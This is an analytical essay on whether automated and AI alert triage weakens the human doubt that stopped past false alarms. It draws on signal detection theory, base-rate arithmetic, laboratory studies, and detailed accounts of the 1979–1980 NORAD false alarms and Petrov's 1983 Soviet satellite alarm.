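# Whether automated alert triage erodes the human skepticism that caught past false alarms

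## What alert triage does and what skepticism means

Alert triage means sorting alerts before a person acts on them. An alert is any signal that an event may need attention, such as a tone at a hospital bed, a line on a security analyst's screen or a missile warning at an air-defence centre. Hospitals, security teams and armed forces often receive more alerts than anyone can examine, so they use software, and increasingly AI, to decide which ones a person sees. Several false warnings of nuclear attack, including those of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, ended harmlessly after people doubted or checked what their machines showed them. One worry is that if software now removes most false alarms before anyone sees them, people may lose the habit of doubting alerts and may not be ready to question a false one that the software misses.

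A false alarm is an alert that goes off when the event it warns of is not happening. A miss is a real event for which no alert reaches the person responsible, either because the detector never fires or because the triage software discards the alert. In a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders, the first stage of triage either closes an alert or passes it up for deeper analysis. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review. A wrong closure can therefore be a miss that nobody notices.

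Software can sort alerts in four ways. It can suppress an alert, as a spam filter does; Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* lists AI spam blocking among the features of a service with 3 billion users. It can rank alerts. Google's AI Inbox, which Android Authority (2026) described at its announcement, puts mail from contacts and frequent correspondents first. It can escalate an alert, as when a phone on "do not disturb" rings because the same person has called twice in a few minutes. Or it can summarise several messages in one line. These categories overlap, since an alert ranked 400th is effectively suppressed if the analyst only reaches the 50th.

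Summarising can create a false alarm where none existed, even though it looks like the mildest of the four. Before the PDC World Darts final had been played, some iPhone users received an Apple AI summary of news notifications, under the BBC's logo, stating that Luke Littler had won. Another summary falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, then facing a murder charge, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists both. Apple then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

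### Threshold and discrimination

Radar researchers did much of the early work on signal detection theory, and psychologists adopted it in the 1950s to describe how people decide under uncertainty. In this theory, every case produces some amount of evidence that the event is real. Real events tend to produce more evidence than false ones, but the amounts overlap. The observer acts when the evidence exceeds a chosen level, called the response threshold. Discrimination is how well the observer can tell real events from false ones, wherever the threshold is set. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce false alarms and misses at the same time, the observer needs better evidence or has to make better use of it.

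The theory measures both quantities from two rates: the hit rate *H*, the share of real events that get a response, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of non-events that get one. Writing *z* for the function that turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where *d′* is discrimination and *c* is the threshold, negative when the observer leans towards responding. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used an alarm that fired for 80% of faulty containers in a simulated chemical plant and for 40% of good ones. That gives a *d′* of about 1.09 and a *c* of about −0.29. Raise the threshold until the alarm fires for only 20% of good containers, and it will catch only 60% of the faulty ones. It is a quieter alarm and no better at its job.

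The same arithmetic applies to a person judging a machine's output. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using it to separate overseers' sensitivity to an AI system's errors from their general readiness to declare an error.

Skepticism here means withholding belief in an alert while checking it against other evidence. An indifferent operator ignores the alert without checking it. An operator with a blanket distrust of the machine may look at the alert but has already decided that it is wrong, and a confirming radar track would not change that. Both operators, like the skeptic, get the right result when the alert is false, but only the skeptic gets it when the alert is real. In the theory's terms, indifference and blanket distrust are both very high thresholds, which reduce hits and false alarms together, whereas checking brings in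 new evidence and so improves discrimination. A false alarm that ended well is therefore not enough to show skepticism. We also need to know what the person did between the alert and the decision, and preferably what they would have done if the check had confirmed the alert.

Manzey and colleagues separated these reactions in the laboratory. Over four experiments, 256 students handled the plant's alarm while other tasks competed for their time. The experimenters kept the alarm the same but varied how many containers were faulty, so the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, the students could not check whether an alarm was true. Where half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of all alarms. This was sensible when most alarms were false, because missing a fault and acting on a false alarm carried the same penalty.

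In the second experiment, participants could check whether an alarm was true. The check took about eight seconds and was always right, and the widespread ignoring of alarms almost disappeared. Even the students whose alarms were 90% false checked most of them. They also did best, with 98% of their decisions on alarms correct, compared with 82% in the group where 70% of alarms were true and 87% where 90% were. People with more reliable alarms more often complied without checking and made more errors as a result. Nearly doubling the time a check took changed little. Adding another task had a larger effect, and three of the 12 people in the group with 90% false alarms went back to ignoring almost all of them.

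These were short sessions with students and a check that was never wrong, so they are weak evidence about someone in their tenth year of night shifts. Still, they show that people can stay skeptical through a stream of false alarms if checking is easy and they have time for it.

Skepticism requires judging whether advice is right, which a stubborn person can fail to do. Researchers on AI advice use the term "appropriate reliance" for telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, a definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured something close to this across ten datasets and more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they switched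 in about 20%. So people mostly kept to their first judgment but were still poor at telling good advice from bad.

### What a filter does to the odds

How much to trust an alert depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the real event occurs among all the cases examined. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with the standard example of a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people than sick people that false positives far outnumber true ones.

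His main case is a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, perhaps 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one per 1,000, about 2% would be real. Security teams do face similar numbers. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, cites tens of thousands of alerts a day and false-positive rates approaching 99%, but it also cites industry surveys that put the share at 40–45%, so the figure evidently depends a lot on who is counting and what they count.

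Now put a filter in front of the person. Of 10,000 alerts, 10 are real. The filter passes 90% of the real ones and 0.1% of the false ones, which leaves 9 real alerts and about 10 false. The chance that a displayed alert is real is then

$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 9{,}990 \times 0.001} \approx 0.47$$

Before filtering it was 0.1%. The price is that one real event in ten never appears on the screen.

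Analysts are right to believe displayed alerts more after this change, because the filter has multiplied the odds that an alert is real by 900 (0.9 divided by 0.001). An analyst might act once an alert is more likely to be real than not. Without the filter, she needs corroboration that is about 1,000 times more likely if the event is real than if it is not. With the filter, almost any supporting evidence is enough. A colleague may think she has become credulous, even though her standard for acting has not changed.

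Erosion has to mean something further, and one form is trusting alerts more than the odds justify. Suppose the filter deteriorates and starts to pass 1% of false alerts instead of 0.1%. The screen now shows 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any one is real drops to 8%. An analyst who still puts that chance at 50% trusts the filter too much. A 1% rate is plausible. Tsegai and colleagues tested AI agents on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. Five common designs each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The team's own redesigned system missed 3.1%, and its results imply that it passed roughly 1% of the benign alerts. Nearly everything it escalated was real because attacks were so common in the test. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one escalated alert in ten would be real. Someone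 who learned to trust the system on the test alerts would trust it far too much at that lower base rate.

A fall in discrimination, the ability to tell real alerts from false ones, would also be erosion. Suppose the analyst could once separate the nine real alerts from the ten false ones by looking at the raw data. If after some years with the filter she no longer looks, or no longer knows what to look for, she has lost a habit or a skill, and the arithmetic does not justify that loss.

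Suppressed alerts raise a separate problem. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is holding back when there is none. People can be cautious about reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students search blurry images for a digit with help from a fallible cueing system, and let them take a second look for a small penalty. The students re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues, apparently because they minded missing a target more than raising a false alarm. But they could see the "no target" message and press a button to re-check it. A filter that suppresses an alert usually offers neither a message nor a way to re-check, so people cannot apply the same caution.

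### The erosion argument

The worry about nuclear warnings and modern filters can now take the form of an argument.

1. People stopped past false alarms by doubting and checking them.
2. Their doubt rested on experience of false alarms and on independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not pass through the suspect system and does not share its causes of error.
3. Triage reduces both.
4. Filters will still pass some false alarms, and will create some of their own.

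Therefore people are likelier to believe the false alarms that remain.

Premise 3 combines two claims that need different support, one about lost experience and one about lost independent evidence. In the example, the analyst clearly loses experience, since she used to see 9,990 false alarms and now sees ten. Experiments are needed to show whether that changes behaviour, and the chemical-plant study only partly supports the claim that it does. The students switched from checking alarms to complying directly mainly when 70% or 90% of alarms were true. At 50%, close to the example's 47%, they still checked most of them. Whether the analyst loses independent evidence depends on the form of triage. A ranked list can leave the raw data one click away, while a summary may replace it. If the filter has already used every sensor she would have consulted, her check repeats its work, including its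 mistakes.

Even a perfectly rational analyst would be more likely to believe a false alarm that gets past a good filter, because the filter stops most false alarms. An argument against triage therefore needs the stronger claim that people believe these alarms more than the odds warrant, or check them less well than they otherwise would. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, despite available evidence that the system is wrong.

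The conclusion also applies to each alarm, not to the total number of false alarms people act on. In the example, the filter removes 999 of every 1,000 false alarms, so people would have to become about a thousand times more likely to believe each remaining one before they acted on more false alarms than they did without the filter. That is a strong point in triage's favour, but it assumes that the filter stops dangerous false alarms as readily as trivial ones, which it probably does not. The false alarms that get through will tend to be those that look most like real alarms, and they may be the same ones that would have fooled people anyway.

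Two rival views locate the danger elsewhere. The first is that floods of false alarms destroy judgment through alarm fatigue. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all of them. The second is that the design of the whole system matters more than any individual doubter, and Berger and colleagues offer some support for this. In all ten of their datasets, having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person to settle disagreements, beat showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

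## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 and again in June 1980, screens at American command posts falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Officials wrote memos about the alarms within days, two senators ran an inquiry, and congressional auditors later investigated. We therefore know a good deal about what people did in the minutes after each alarm, which makes these cases a fair test of the first premise, that people stopped past false alarms by doubting and checking them.

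### From sensor to command post

Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the warning system's three layers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites and radars watched for missiles. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air-defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined their data. Staff at four command posts then read the results: NORAD's own; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland.

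The main safeguard was confirmation by two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars track a solid object in flight, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Satellites should detect a missile shortly after launch, and radars some minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one can take less, so nobody could wait long for radar confirmation.

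The satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data straight to all four posts. The other sensors sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. An officer at SAC watching for submarine-launched missiles therefore had two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers. He had only NORAD's analysis of the data from the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles.

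When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts joined a missile display conference to assess it. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began measures to protect forces on the ground. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President.

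People did this alert triage. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine display conferences, on things like harmless heat sources and repositioned sensors, and 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69, or about twelve conferences a day in total. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in those eighteen months, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on 6 June 1980. That is probably a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, places the incident below that level.

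This practice gave the staff long experience of doubting sensors but very little of doubting the computers and communication equipment that carried the sensors' reports. Each of the 3,703 routine conferences began with a sensor detecting something physical or with a change to the sensors themselves. NORAD thought that computers and communication equipment produced false indications only two or three times a year, and nobody kept records of them before June 1980.

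At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon put Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a conference call. A West Coast radar had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that it was "a very chilling experience" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system. The duty officer considered a call that would have brought in the Defense Secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body, but two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, had reported that investigators found that explanation increasingly unlikely.

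On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four real missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that such launches were not unusual. But one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so the officers convened a threat assessment conference. They would not have escalated the sensor report if they had distrusted everything on their screens.

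### 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display and went out automatically to the other posts. In a secret memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false and began the procedures for a mass raid. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, attributes their difficulty to the display, which had the signature of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The screens at SAC and the Pentagon showed the same thing, but they did not independently confirm the attack because one computer system supplied them all.

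Direct sensor feeds allowed officers to recognize the false alarm. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in less than a minute that would not have appeared in a real mass attack. At NORAD, the inconsistencies emerged after about a minute. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but neither the radars nor the satellites had detected them. Brown stressed that both kinds of sensor were working normally. Without knowing that, officers could not have treated the lack of detections as evidence against an attack.

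Ten fighters took off anyway, and so did the plane from which the President would have commanded a nuclear war, though neither he nor the Defense Secretary was on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert of any nuclear force. Brown's account is the better evidence. He had reason to reassure the President, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and admitted that the fighters and the command plane worried him.

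Accounts differ on how long the dismissal took. According to Brown, the conference reached its verdict less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight to assess that no attack was under way. Both may be right if NORAD made its formal assessment after the conference had reached its verdict. According to a headline from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack "was underway". That can hardly be true, and the headline is probably missing a "no". Otherwise NORAD would have contradicted the conference two minutes after it dismissed the alarm, and the next step would have been a missile attack conference, which never took place.

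In the 1979 false alarm, NORAD was using simulation software to test its own computers when the data crossed into the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which calls the popular story that someone loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but officials had refused for lack of funds.

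Brown told Carter that new rules had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence, since nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. But test data passed as real twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a computer at a radar site not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly during a test and sent out simulated data as real. Under the new rules, the organisers had notified all users 72 hours ahead and kept them on an open voice line, so people recognised the error immediately.

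### May and June 1980

The next failure began on 28 May with a six-second warning of 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen and 9,000 on the alternate centre's. Nobody alerted any forces. Brown described this episode and the two that followed in his 7 June memo to Carter, the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted half an hour. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs it from records that do not always agree and puts its start at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time.

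| Minutes after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC's screen has cleared; crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
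| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD gives its formal "no" |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a device that put NORAD's warnings into message form. NORAD checked that its lines were open by constantly sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some zeros to 2s, affecting different posts at different times. Podvig points out that this does not explain the 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May. In July, Brown told Carter, to the President's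 evident surprise, that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack. NORAD knew that the sensors had detected nothing, but it had no display of what was going out to SAC and the other posts. Hart and Goldwater wrote that SAC's staff telephoned NORAD almost at once about what their display showed. Podvig found no other account that mentions the call.

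Brown wrote that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because their display boards showed both the computer's output and the sensors' reports, and the sensors had reported nothing. Hart and Goldwater's interviews with Air Force personnel give two more reasons. The numbers didn't follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. At one point the display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

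After 3 June NORAD changed its program so that it would automatically recognise the error if it came back. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura 1980), a talking paper from NORAD's operations staff, calls this change a "software trap". NORAD then put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and the trap did not catch the false data in time. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start engines. NORAD gave its formal "no" after three and a half minutes, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first display. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

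The engineers had built the trap to catch one known fault, and it failed when the fault first recurred, three days later. This gives limited but direct support to the fourth premise, that filters will still pass some false alarms. The failure did little harm because people at the receiving end could still compare the display with sensor data.

The best-known story about these alarms may date from 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff and later CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before he would call the President. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles and then, a minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979,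 as does IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). In a version of the same article published the following month, Kimball moved the call to 3 June 1980.

Brzezinski's story, as Gates retold it, fits the June alarm better than the November one. The alarm of 3 June came in the middle of the night and lasted long enough for three calls. In November the conference dismissed the alarm within six minutes. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarises a press report in which officials said that the November alarm happened in the morning and did not seem urgent enough to notify top officials. The figure 2,200 also looks like an error produced by the chip, though the records of 3 June do not list that exact number. However, Gates blamed exercise tapes, which were involved in the November alarm, so he or Brzezinski may have merged the two events.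 If the call took place on 3 June, the warning came within a minute of reaching the President when, by Hart and Goldwater's account, every command post already believed that it was false.

### How far doubt stopped them

Officers caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking them against independent evidence that designers had put on their displays. Their doubt had little to do with temperament. The premise that human skepticism caught past false alarms holds for these cases if skepticism includes ordinary staff comparing two displays as they had been trained to do.

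A rough calculation shows how much the sensors contributed. Take NORAD's estimate of two or three computer errors a year, and assume that each one could look like a mass attack. A false display then has about a 1 in 146 chance of appearing on any given day. Suppose an officer in a severe crisis puts the chance of a real attack that day at 1%, and suppose working satellites would miss a mass attack one time in a hundred. If the display lights up and the satellites stay silent, the odds of a real attack are

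$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 146 \times \frac{1}{100} \approx 0.015$$

or a probability of about 1.5%. Without the satellites it would be about 60%. On a calm day, if the officer had started from a chance of 1 in 100,000, the display alone would have brought him only to about 0.15%. The chances of attack and of a satellite miss are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on the exact figures. In 1979 and 1980 the absence of a crisis made doubt easy. In a crisis, the sensors would have had to supply nearly all of it.

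Scott Sagan, a professor at Stanford, made a similar point about luck in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, jumpier officials might have launched the bombers or done worse. His larger criticism was of the organisation, whose officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape when the fault lay in how they had designed parts of the command system. Each harmless ending helped persuade them that the system was "foolproof". The record of fixes partly supports him. Officials had refused the separate test computer before November 1979, and GAO later put the cost of the off-site test facility at $16 million. NORAD had also chosen to test its lines with messages in the format of a real attack warning, so a single failed component could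 generate a false warning of attack.

On 7 June, Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". But on 13 June, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) expressed confidence that "human safeguards" would catch all false alerts, whatever their cause, and saw "no chance" of any irretrievable action. The later memo offered Carter answers to questions about the alarms, which may explain its tone. A handful of successes, all outside a crisis, cannot support his claim about all false alerts.

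The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the opening of a propaganda campaign, although he had found the October call chilling. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought Washington could not fault the Soviets for worrying. He wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

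Podvig's criticism bears most directly on the premise that human skepticism caught these false alarms. He argues that the crews had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists prescribed what to do when that screen lit up. He sees no reasonable explanation for the threat assessment conference of 3 June. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the duty officer called it to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat, which Podvig finds far too generous. Podvig's view is more convincing, because NORAD had assessed the data as false nine minutes before the officer called the conference, and calling it sent a command plane into the air over the Pacific. He is less convincing when he says that the officers should not have convened even a missile display conference on either day. Four posts with different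 screens used that conference to compare what they saw, so it was a form of checking.

SAC's response on 3 June was more defensible than it looks. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. There was a case for such a low threshold, since starting engines is reversible and bombers caught on the ground are lost. Launching an attack would have required much more evidence and the President's approval. People therefore exercised doubt mainly over the gravest decisions, and hardly at all over the early ones. The 6 June alert is harder to defend, because SAC knew by then that the system was producing false warnings, and it kept its crews on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended.

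Hart and Goldwater were satisfied that the people had "correctly evaluated" the machine's errors. But they asked whether the controllers would have coped with a real attack if stray data had come first, which the outcome could not settle. They doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every case, and asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between checklists and judgment.

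### False alarms and the real one

Brown also worried about alarm fatigue, the rival concern to the erosion argument. In his memo of 7 June, he told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored.

The evidence that this had begun to happen is weak. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that many officers took the June 1980 alarm less seriously than the November 1979 alarm. That could be fatigue, but it could equally be sound judgment, since the June screens contradicted each other and the November screens had shown a coherent attack. SAC's first response did not slow down either. It alerted its crews about two minutes after the first display on 3 June and did the same on 6 June.

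The changes that followed mostly gave people better evidence. NORAD's command post got a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and the line-check message no longer resembled an attack warning. A fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June, and that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Defense Department, describes an interim measure called Voice Tell. Until a review of the whole system was complete, a secure telephone link would stay open between NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon so that they could overrule a false display. SAC's new instructions required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. By Budura's account, SAC would wait until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived. This made a false alert less likely but added some delay to a real one.

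Hart and Goldwater also wanted the job of deciding whether the country was under attack to stay separate from the job of responding to it. The extent of the new procedures is still partly secret. The Defense Department's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a 14 June memo declassified in January 2025, records a conference call to ensure all commands understood the new rules, but censors have blacked out the rules. Auditors returned to the subject in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* and found that NORAD had worked on the faults behind the false events, but the events had continued.

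## The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

In 1979 and 1980, American officers could dismiss false warnings of attack because their sensors were working and had detected nothing. In the best-known Soviet false alarm, the sensor system was at fault. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported missiles rising from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellites' control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a real rocket off Norway, but the crew did not know that scientists had launched it. Hardly any official documents on these two alarms are public, so most of the evidence comes from memoirs and interviews.

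### How sunlight looked like an attack

The satellites, called Oko ("Eye"), detected the heat of a missile's exhaust with infrared sensors. While American warning satellites looked down on the whole face of the Earth, Oko satellites looked at its edge, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against the black of space. PBS explains that this view should also have reduced false alarms, because light reflected from clouds or snow had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere, which absorbed much of it.

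Each satellite got that view from an elongated orbit that carried it nearly 40,000 km above the northern hemisphere. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), a satellite could see the American missile fields from the right angle for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage took at least four satellites. Seven were working in September 1983, and for most of the day more than one had the fields in view. This overlap reduced the chance that sunlight would blind every satellite at once and cause the Soviet Union to miss a real launch, but on this night sunlight caused a false alarm.

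According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, lay directly between it and the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one point. Near the equinox, though, the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected many times more light than usual towards the sensor. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the light. Forden and colleagues guess that one cloud after another caught the sun, causing the system to report first one launch and eventually five. This fits the conclusion of a Soviet commission, which reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

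A computer turned that light into an attack warning. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how it processed the satellite's data automatically, with an algorithm deciding what counted as a launch. Petrov's screen showed the word "launch" and, after more detections, "missile strike". The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Interviewed 30 years later for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get that far. If all those checks used the same satellite's signal, they could all share one mistake.

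### What Petrov had to go on

Petrov's crew tested the equipment and software and found no fault. His doubts came largely from what he already knew about the system. He was an engineer, and according to Chatham House, a London think tank whose account relies mainly on interviews he gave, he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. The military had accepted Oko for service only in December 1982, after six of its first 13 satellites had lasted 100 days or less. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are also more common early in a warning system's life. Petrov had good reason to think the system could be wrong, but no proof that it was wrong that night.

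The top rating made Petrov more suspicious, because he doubted that a target could pass every check in those conditions. He may have known from his debugging that real launches rarely scored so well, in which case a perfect score was evidence of a fault. Without that knowledge his reasoning is weaker, because a low rating would also have been a reason for doubt, and someone who can hold any rating against a machine is no longer really checking it. What he told the BBC doesn't show whether he had that knowledge.

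He also had no confirmation from ground radar. An Associated Press interview in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* gives this as a reason for his decision, but it should have counted for little. Soviet radars could detect missiles only after they rose over the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact, and the satellites were meant to extend the warning to about 30 minutes. The radars would therefore have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. The lack of any detection by American satellites in 1979 was far better evidence of a false alarm, because they would have detected a real attack almost at once.

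Petrov could have learned more from the satellite's telescope images, because they bypassed the software that had raised the alarm. Podvig writes that the visual check did not confirm a launch. The BBC reports that a separate group of operators told Petrov they had registered no missiles, but they were only a support service, and the rules required him to go by the computer. Chatham House, however, writes that poor weather ruled out a visual check. If the operators had a clear view, the absence of missiles in the images was the best evidence Petrov had; otherwise, he had almost nothing independent of the system he doubted. Chatham House adds that other Oko satellites gave matching readings, which is hard to reconcile with a reflection that depended on one satellite's exact position.

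The rest of Petrov's reasoning was inference. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) recounts that his training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he could see no sense in starting a war with five. He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, even though relations were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* likewise rates the probability of an unprovoked strike as minimal even at times of extreme tension, although Soviet forces prepared for one. These beliefs about American intentions were reasonable, but Petrov could not check them that night.

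He later put the odds at 50-50 and said he had never been sure. His evidence probably favored a false alarm more strongly than that. Suppose he started from even odds, that a real attack would open with so few missiles one time in 20, and that a false alarm would show so few half the time. The number of missiles alone would cut the chance of a real attack to about 9%. These figures are invented, but any plausible ones would also lower the chance.

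If Petrov did think the odds were 50-50, he reported more certainty than he had. There was a case for doing so, because wrongly calling a real attack false would have delayed his superiors by some minutes, until the radars picked up the warheads, whereas wrongly confirming a false one might have done far more harm. But he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about whether he would start a war. He was only trying to decide how far to trust the computer.

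Luck also played a part. Petrov was filling in for a sick colleague, and he believed that the others on his team, career soldiers who had learned to obey orders, would have passed the alarm on as real. The clouds happened to produce only five false missiles. If there had been hundreds, he would have lost his strongest argument for doubting the alarm, and PBS suggests that the Soviet Union might then have launched its own missiles.

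The army reprimanded Petrov for mistakes in his logbook. From 1984 it kept a warning satellite over the Atlantic to watch the missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one satellite would have a view free of reflections.

### Whether Petrov averted a war

Podvig thinks that nuclear war was never close, although in the popular story Petrov's call prevented one. He did tell Korducki that the call took "courage and guts".

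Podvig writes that Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself, because the system apparently sent it automatically all the way to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed. The BBC article says Petrov decided not to tell his superiors, but it also says he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction, which fits Podvig's version. The early-warning army (which also ran the radars), the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff each had a command centre above Petrov's. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real.

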